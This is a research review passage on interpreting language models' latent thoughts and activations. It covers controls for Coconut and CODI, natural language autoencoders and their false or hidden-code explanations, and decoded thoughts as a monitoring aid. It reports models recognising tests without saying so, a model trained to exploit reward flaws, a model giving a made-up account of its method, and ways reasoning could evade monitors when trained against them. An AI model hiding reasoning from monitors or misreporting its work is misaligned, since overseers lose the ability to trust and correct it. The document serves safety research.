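Researchers have often taken readable vectors as evidence of how a model reasons. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's thoughts on logic puzzles gave weight to several categories at once and then narrowed to the right one. They interpreted this as a parallel search through many paths. Shen and colleagues found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts on arithmetic, which suggested that the model used those thoughts as a scratchpad. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same patterns appear in models that lack the mechanism the patterns are supposed to reveal.

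Their main control was a GPT-2 model trained through the same stages as Coconut, except that it received fixed learned tokens at the thought positions and so had no feedback loop. A second control kept Coconut's loop, but 30% of the time its training examples came from other stages.

On the puzzles, the control without the loop showed the same apparent search as Coconut, and the control with the loop and the altered schedule showed the reverse. The pattern therefore depends on the training schedule and isn't evidence of what the loop does.

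On arithmetic, the tokens decoded by vocabulary projection matched the written intermediate results more often for the control without the loop than for CODI. But the control answered only 26.4% of questions correctly, compared with 41.8% for CODI, so judging the two models by their readable steps would have favored the less accurate one.

The effect of removing the thoughts also didn't line up with how readable they were.

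| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without the loop | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Control with altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The control without the loop lost only 5 points on arithmetic. The other control did better without its thoughts, even though vocabulary projection could find intermediate results in them too.

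Aswal and colleagues then ran a test that resembles the twin test. They ran the model on one question, saved its internal states, and inserted some of them into a run on a question with a different answer. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions back towards those for the first question:

$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first question} \,\|\, \text{second question with inserted states})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first question} \,\|\, \text{second question})}$$

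A value of 1 means the inserted states completely restored the first question's predictions, and 0 means they made no difference. On the puzzles, inserting the thoughts had an effect near zero in every model. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts together had the largest effect of any part of the input for Coconut, CODI and the control with the altered schedule. Inserting one thought at a time had only a small effect, which is a reason to be careful with accounts that assign a specific step to a specific vector.

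They object to dividing thoughts into used and bypassed, as Cui and colleagues do, because a model may have several ways to reach an answer, and removing the thoughts only shows that one of those ways was enough. To look for weaker influence, they found the directions within each thought that the model's error was most sensitive to and amplified them up to 100 times. On the puzzles, this changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did, although removing the thoughts had no effect.

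The vectors therefore had some influence on the answer. But an inspector needs to know their influence at normal strength, which was negligible on these puzzles. Aswal and colleagues warn that such interventions can push a model into states it would never reach in use. They also tested only small models with six thoughts each.

They conclude that readable content can suggest what a model might be doing, and that only matched controls and interventions can show whether it is. Seddik and Fard set a formal condition for the intervention. If a thought $T$ really replaces the written reasoning $u$, then swapping one for the other should leave the probability of any following text $v$ unchanged:

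$$P(v \mid q, u) = P(v \mid q, T)$$

The equation isn't enough by itself, because a model that can answer from the question alone will satisfy it with almost any $T$. The score therefore compares results with the thought to results with nothing in its place.

FLaRe did better than its rivals on an intervention test, but it hasn't been tested against a matched control. Ouali and colleagues used a model with six pauses as a baseline for readable steps. That baseline was easy to beat because, unlike the control used by Aswal and colleagues, it wasn't trained to put reasoning into the pauses.

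A stricter control would be a copy of FLaRe that uses the same codes and flow matching but generates its answer without access to the thought. Flow matching would still train the copy to generate codes for good solutions, and the decoder would probably still recover the intermediate results for about half of the questions. The copy's follow rate in the twin test would be zero.

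## Autoencoders that read an ordinary model's activations

The decoders in LaDiR and FLaRe can read only models trained to reason in their codes. Ordinary language models also compute in vectors, called activations, but nobody knows the correct text for an activation, so researchers can't train a decoder on matching pairs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for pairs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one model turns an activation into text and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text alone. This reverses the order of a text autoencoder, which turns text into a vector and then back into text.

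### Training on the rebuilding error

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned projection turns its vector at the last token into the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes the squared error

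$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_V(r \mid h)}\left[\|h - \hat h(r)\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $r$ is the verbalizer's text and $\hat h(r)$ is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because it outputs separate tokens and the error has no gradient through a choice of token. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation it writes several texts, and training makes the texts with the smallest errors more likely.

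This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the error kept falling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses, written as summaries, about what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A KL penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style of writing. This penalty compares two distributions over text, unlike the KL term in a VAE, which compares distributions over codes.

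They score an NLA by how far its error falls below $V$, the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]$$

That guess scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. With the summaries alone, an NLA scores between 0.3 and 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. A text of under 500 tokens can therefore capture most of the variation in an activation, but at least a fifth is missing.

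### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. When it answered one in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

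In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

NLAs also showed signs that models recognized tests without saying so. The researchers checked the explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 16% on a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% on ordinary user conversations.

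These rates moved as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an activation recording only how artificial a prompt looked would pass the same checks. The method can also miss suspicion that the model has expressed in its own text. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations revealed less awareness than that text did, even for tokens right next to the written suspicion.

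In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that the researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. With an NLA but no training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% with other tools. An NLA for a later layer of the same model revealed some of the model's odd behaviors but not the motive.

A verbalizer could also score well by rewriting the text around the activation, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the usual objection to such methods. One way to check for this is to use models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and verbalized the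 difference. They recovered the secret word for most of the models, which they couldn't have done by copying the text.

### False statements in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of those about people or other entities and 24% of those about details were. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

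On average, deleting a true claim raised the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original, and there is no original to compare with claims about the model's reasoning.

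In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) separately measured how useful and how true the explanations were from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure usefulness, they asked another language model to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates after reading only the explanation.

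| Model under study | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Some of the unsupported claims may accurately describe what the model expected next, which the preceding text can't confirm. Even so, an explanation can clearly identify a passage and still get most of its details wrong. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the NLAs got better at rebuilding activations, whereas the rate stayed flat for the Claude models.

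Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, made the separation between reconstruction score and truth more extreme. They trained one NLA from normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The two reached almost the same score, 0.70 and 0.68. In the second NLA, 99.3% of the claims were still implausible at the end of training. In the normal one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes most to rebuilding the activation. A few true words may therefore have been enough for the second NLA to match the first one's score.

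Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, a partial remedy that resembles flow matching. With a squared-error reward, the best rebuilt activation is the average of all the activations that fit the text. If a text narrows four possible directions (up, down, left and right) to left and right, the average is still zero, so the reward doesn't rise. Flow-NLA instead has the reconstructor remove noise from the activation with the text's help, which rewards the verbalizer for ruling out some of the possibilities. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept the explanations useful. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false claim that helps the prediction can still be rewarded.

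### What each round trip tests

A reasoning VAE encodes text as a vector and decodes the vector back into text, and researchers score the reconstructed text. An NLA reverses the order, turning a vector into text and back, so researchers score the reconstructed vector instead.

The VAE's test compares the decoded text with the original. If the code for 9\*2=18 decodes to 8\*2=16, the comparison exposes the error. This test works only for codes, because a generated thought has no original text. The NLA's test works on any activation the model produces, including those from real conversations, but it has no correct text to compare with.

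An explanation can omit something important and still get a high NLA score, because the score measures variation in the whole vector. If a trace of a hint accounted for 1% of an activation's variance, leaving it out would lower the score by at most about 0.01. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found an omission of this kind. He gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints and compared their answers with those from a run without the hint. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

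An explanation can also help reconstruct an activation even if some of what it claims is false. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that first describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, so the part about the decision, which is what an auditor cares about, could be false with little effect on the score.

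Denamganaï proves, more generally, that no rebuilding score can rule out misleading text, because the score doesn't depend on what the words mean to an outside reader. For example, if a verbalizer always swaps "multiply" and "add" and its reconstructor learns to swap them back, the score stays the same, but anyone reading the text gets the wrong operation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in small models trained on synthetic stories and market listings, where he knew the true content exactly. They appeared in all five standard training runs. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that hadn't trained with the verbalizer, the false wording mostly stopped helping reconstruction, but true claims still helped.

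The evidence from full-sized NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording, but translation would preserve a consistent swap of "multiply" and "add". Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor and found no private convention in the NLA for Qwen, but some sign of one in the NLA for Gemma.

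Most of the specific claims in these NLAs' explanations seem to have little effect on the score, and this is a bigger problem than private codes. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in explanations from the Qwen NLA and detected an effect on rebuilding for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because his test often missed information that he knew was present.

Denamganaï therefore tested whether a reader could use the explanations to tell true accounts from false ones. He scored each reader on a scale where 0% was its performance with explanations from the wrong conversations and 100% was a perfect ranking. Readers of the Qwen explanations scored 58% to 74% at matching a description to the right conversation. When the alternatives differed from the true description in only one or two details, a language model scored 12% with the Qwen explanations and about 25% with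 the Gemma ones. It scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself.

A reasoning VAE is less likely to develop a private code in its text, because people or other models wrote that text before training. Researchers could also adapt the NLA's test by decoding a generated thought, encoding the resulting text, and measuring the distance between the new code and the original thought. A large distance would mean that the text left something out or that the thought was imprecise. Adding noise to known codes would show how much imprecision to expect.

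### Readers trained on other objectives

A model can learn to read activations without reconstructing anything. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training data come from prompts that give the other model a known trait, such as a persona. A commercial language model writes each prompt and a matching question and answer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The reading model receives only the activation and the question, and learns to give the answer.

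This training rewards correct answers but covers only properties that researchers know how to plant. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that earlier readers of this kind were trained and tested narrowly, and trains on a wider range of tasks. The wording of a question can also hint at an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar readers, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 points.

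*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* (iter.ca) tried this on CODI and got interpretations that were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the reader gave 72, the answer to the problem. All the training tasks had involved the final answer, so the reader had probably learned to find little besides that answer.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a reader to predict a model's behavior from its activations. For each token, a simple encoder selects 16 of 32,768 learned concepts from the activation. A language model receives only those concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. It then learns to answer questions while the encoder stays fixed. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to it. An inspector can trace an answer back to a short list of concepts.

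In one experiment, Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for large prime numbers and put the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When they asked the model how it had found the number, its explanation tended to be a clever but made-up method. Their reader and a LatentQA reader both tended to reveal the shortcut. The best results came when they removed the concept list at test time, but the answer cannot be traced without that list.

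Successful prediction doesn't establish a cause either. When the model refused harmful requests, the reader's output gave legal liability as the reason for about half of the refusals, and a law-related concept was active in 48 of 50 cases. The reader's answers came from the same set of concepts, so the two findings are not independent evidence, though Huang and colleagues treat them as corroborating each other. Harmful requests could also activate a legal concept whether or not it led to the refusal.

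### Decoded thoughts as a substitute for written reasoning

If a decoder worked well enough, developers could adopt latent reasoning and monitor the decoded text instead of a written chain of thought. The research notes on iter.ca give a reason this might be safer. Many models can control their written reasoning, for example by thinking in capital letters on request, so a model could write a misleading chain of thought. A latent thought has no readable version for the model to edit, and the model probably has less control over what a separate decoder produces from it. The author still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse for safety.

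Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that an NLA verbalizer's account might be honest even when the model's own would not be, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully. They don't test this.

The argument is weaker for LaDiR and FLaRe than for Coconut. Training teaches their reasoning models to produce vectors that decode to good solutions, which is the skill that faking would require. The decoded text can also mislead without any deception, as when FLaRe answers correctly from the question while its thought decodes to a wrong solution.

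The opposing concern is that latent reasoning lets a model do more computation that people cannot read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measures this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computations a model can carry out without passing through a human-readable state. The paper studies DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that starts from a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the current tokens and one vector for each position to the next step.

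DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if people can't read those vectors, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Engels and colleagues tested this by limiting what the vectors could carry. Each vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model did as well as before on standard tests of coding, mathematics and science. Over 85% of the retained tokens matched or resembled a token at the same or a nearby position in the final text, so they were mostly guesses at that text.

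Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma's written output as with Gemma 4's. But the responses ran over many blocks, which the model writes in order, so much of the reasoning still had to pass through finished text. Within a block, the final text can hide a step. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers, and then replaced it, so a monitor reading only the finished text would miss that digit.

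This is better evidence than a decoder's output alone, because the model had to work from the readable part. A comparable test for FLaRe would decode a thought into text, encode that text, and have the model answer from the new code. If accuracy stayed well above the 47% that FLaRe scores with an average thought, the text would contain most of what the model needs. Hwang and colleagues pass through text in a similar way, which improved accuracy on school arithmetic.

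DiffusionGemma's result may not apply to such models, though, because its vectors are mixtures of token embeddings by design, while FLaRe's can take any value. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make a model's vectors much less readable.

Written reasoning also takes less computation to monitor, because a monitor can read it directly. FLaRe takes an extra half second to decode one short thought. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

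### Rewarding harmless decoded text

Once a monitor reads the decoded text, a developer might be tempted to train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms. The training objective would then be something like

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(a) + \lambda M(r)\right]$$

where $A$ rewards the direct answer $a$, $M$ is higher when the decoded text $r$ looks harmless, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second reward. The model can raise $M$ by giving up harmful reasoning. It can also keep that reasoning and move its thought to a place where the decoder writes something innocent, or do the reasoning while it reads the question and leave the thought out of it. The objective rewards all of these equally, because the answer doesn't depend on the decoded text.

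FLaRe's decoder learned to write the same equations when noise made up about half the variance of its input, so many differences between vectors have no effect on the text. The reasoning model could learn to use those differences to carry information that the text doesn't show.

Written reasoning carries the same risk. Engels and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) for the concern that optimizing a chain of thought can make it less revealing. They also cite a 2026 report by Mallen and Greenblatt that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against written reasoning by accident. With a decoder, a developer could make the same mistake less directly. FLaRe's second stage already selects thoughts by whether their decoded text reaches the right number, and a developer could easily add a filter for suspicious text.

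Dingeto's experiments show how a reward for better text can fail. He rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the rebuilt activation depended on. The score rose, but a separate audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had only merged and rearranged its sentences. In another test, he edited lies into explanations while keeping the rebuilding score high, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. He didn't train a latent reasoning model to produce harmless decoded text, so the size of the risk of doing so is still unknown.

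FLaRe's re-encoding step could limit hidden content, because a model that had to answer from a code made from the decoded text would lose anything the text left out. The model could still reason from the question, however. Dingeto's own remedy is to train the model under study so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts directly from its activations. On a small pretrained model with this training, the classifier still detected the edited lies with high accuracy, while a classifier for a model without it did no better than chance. The method protects only facts that the developer chose in advance.
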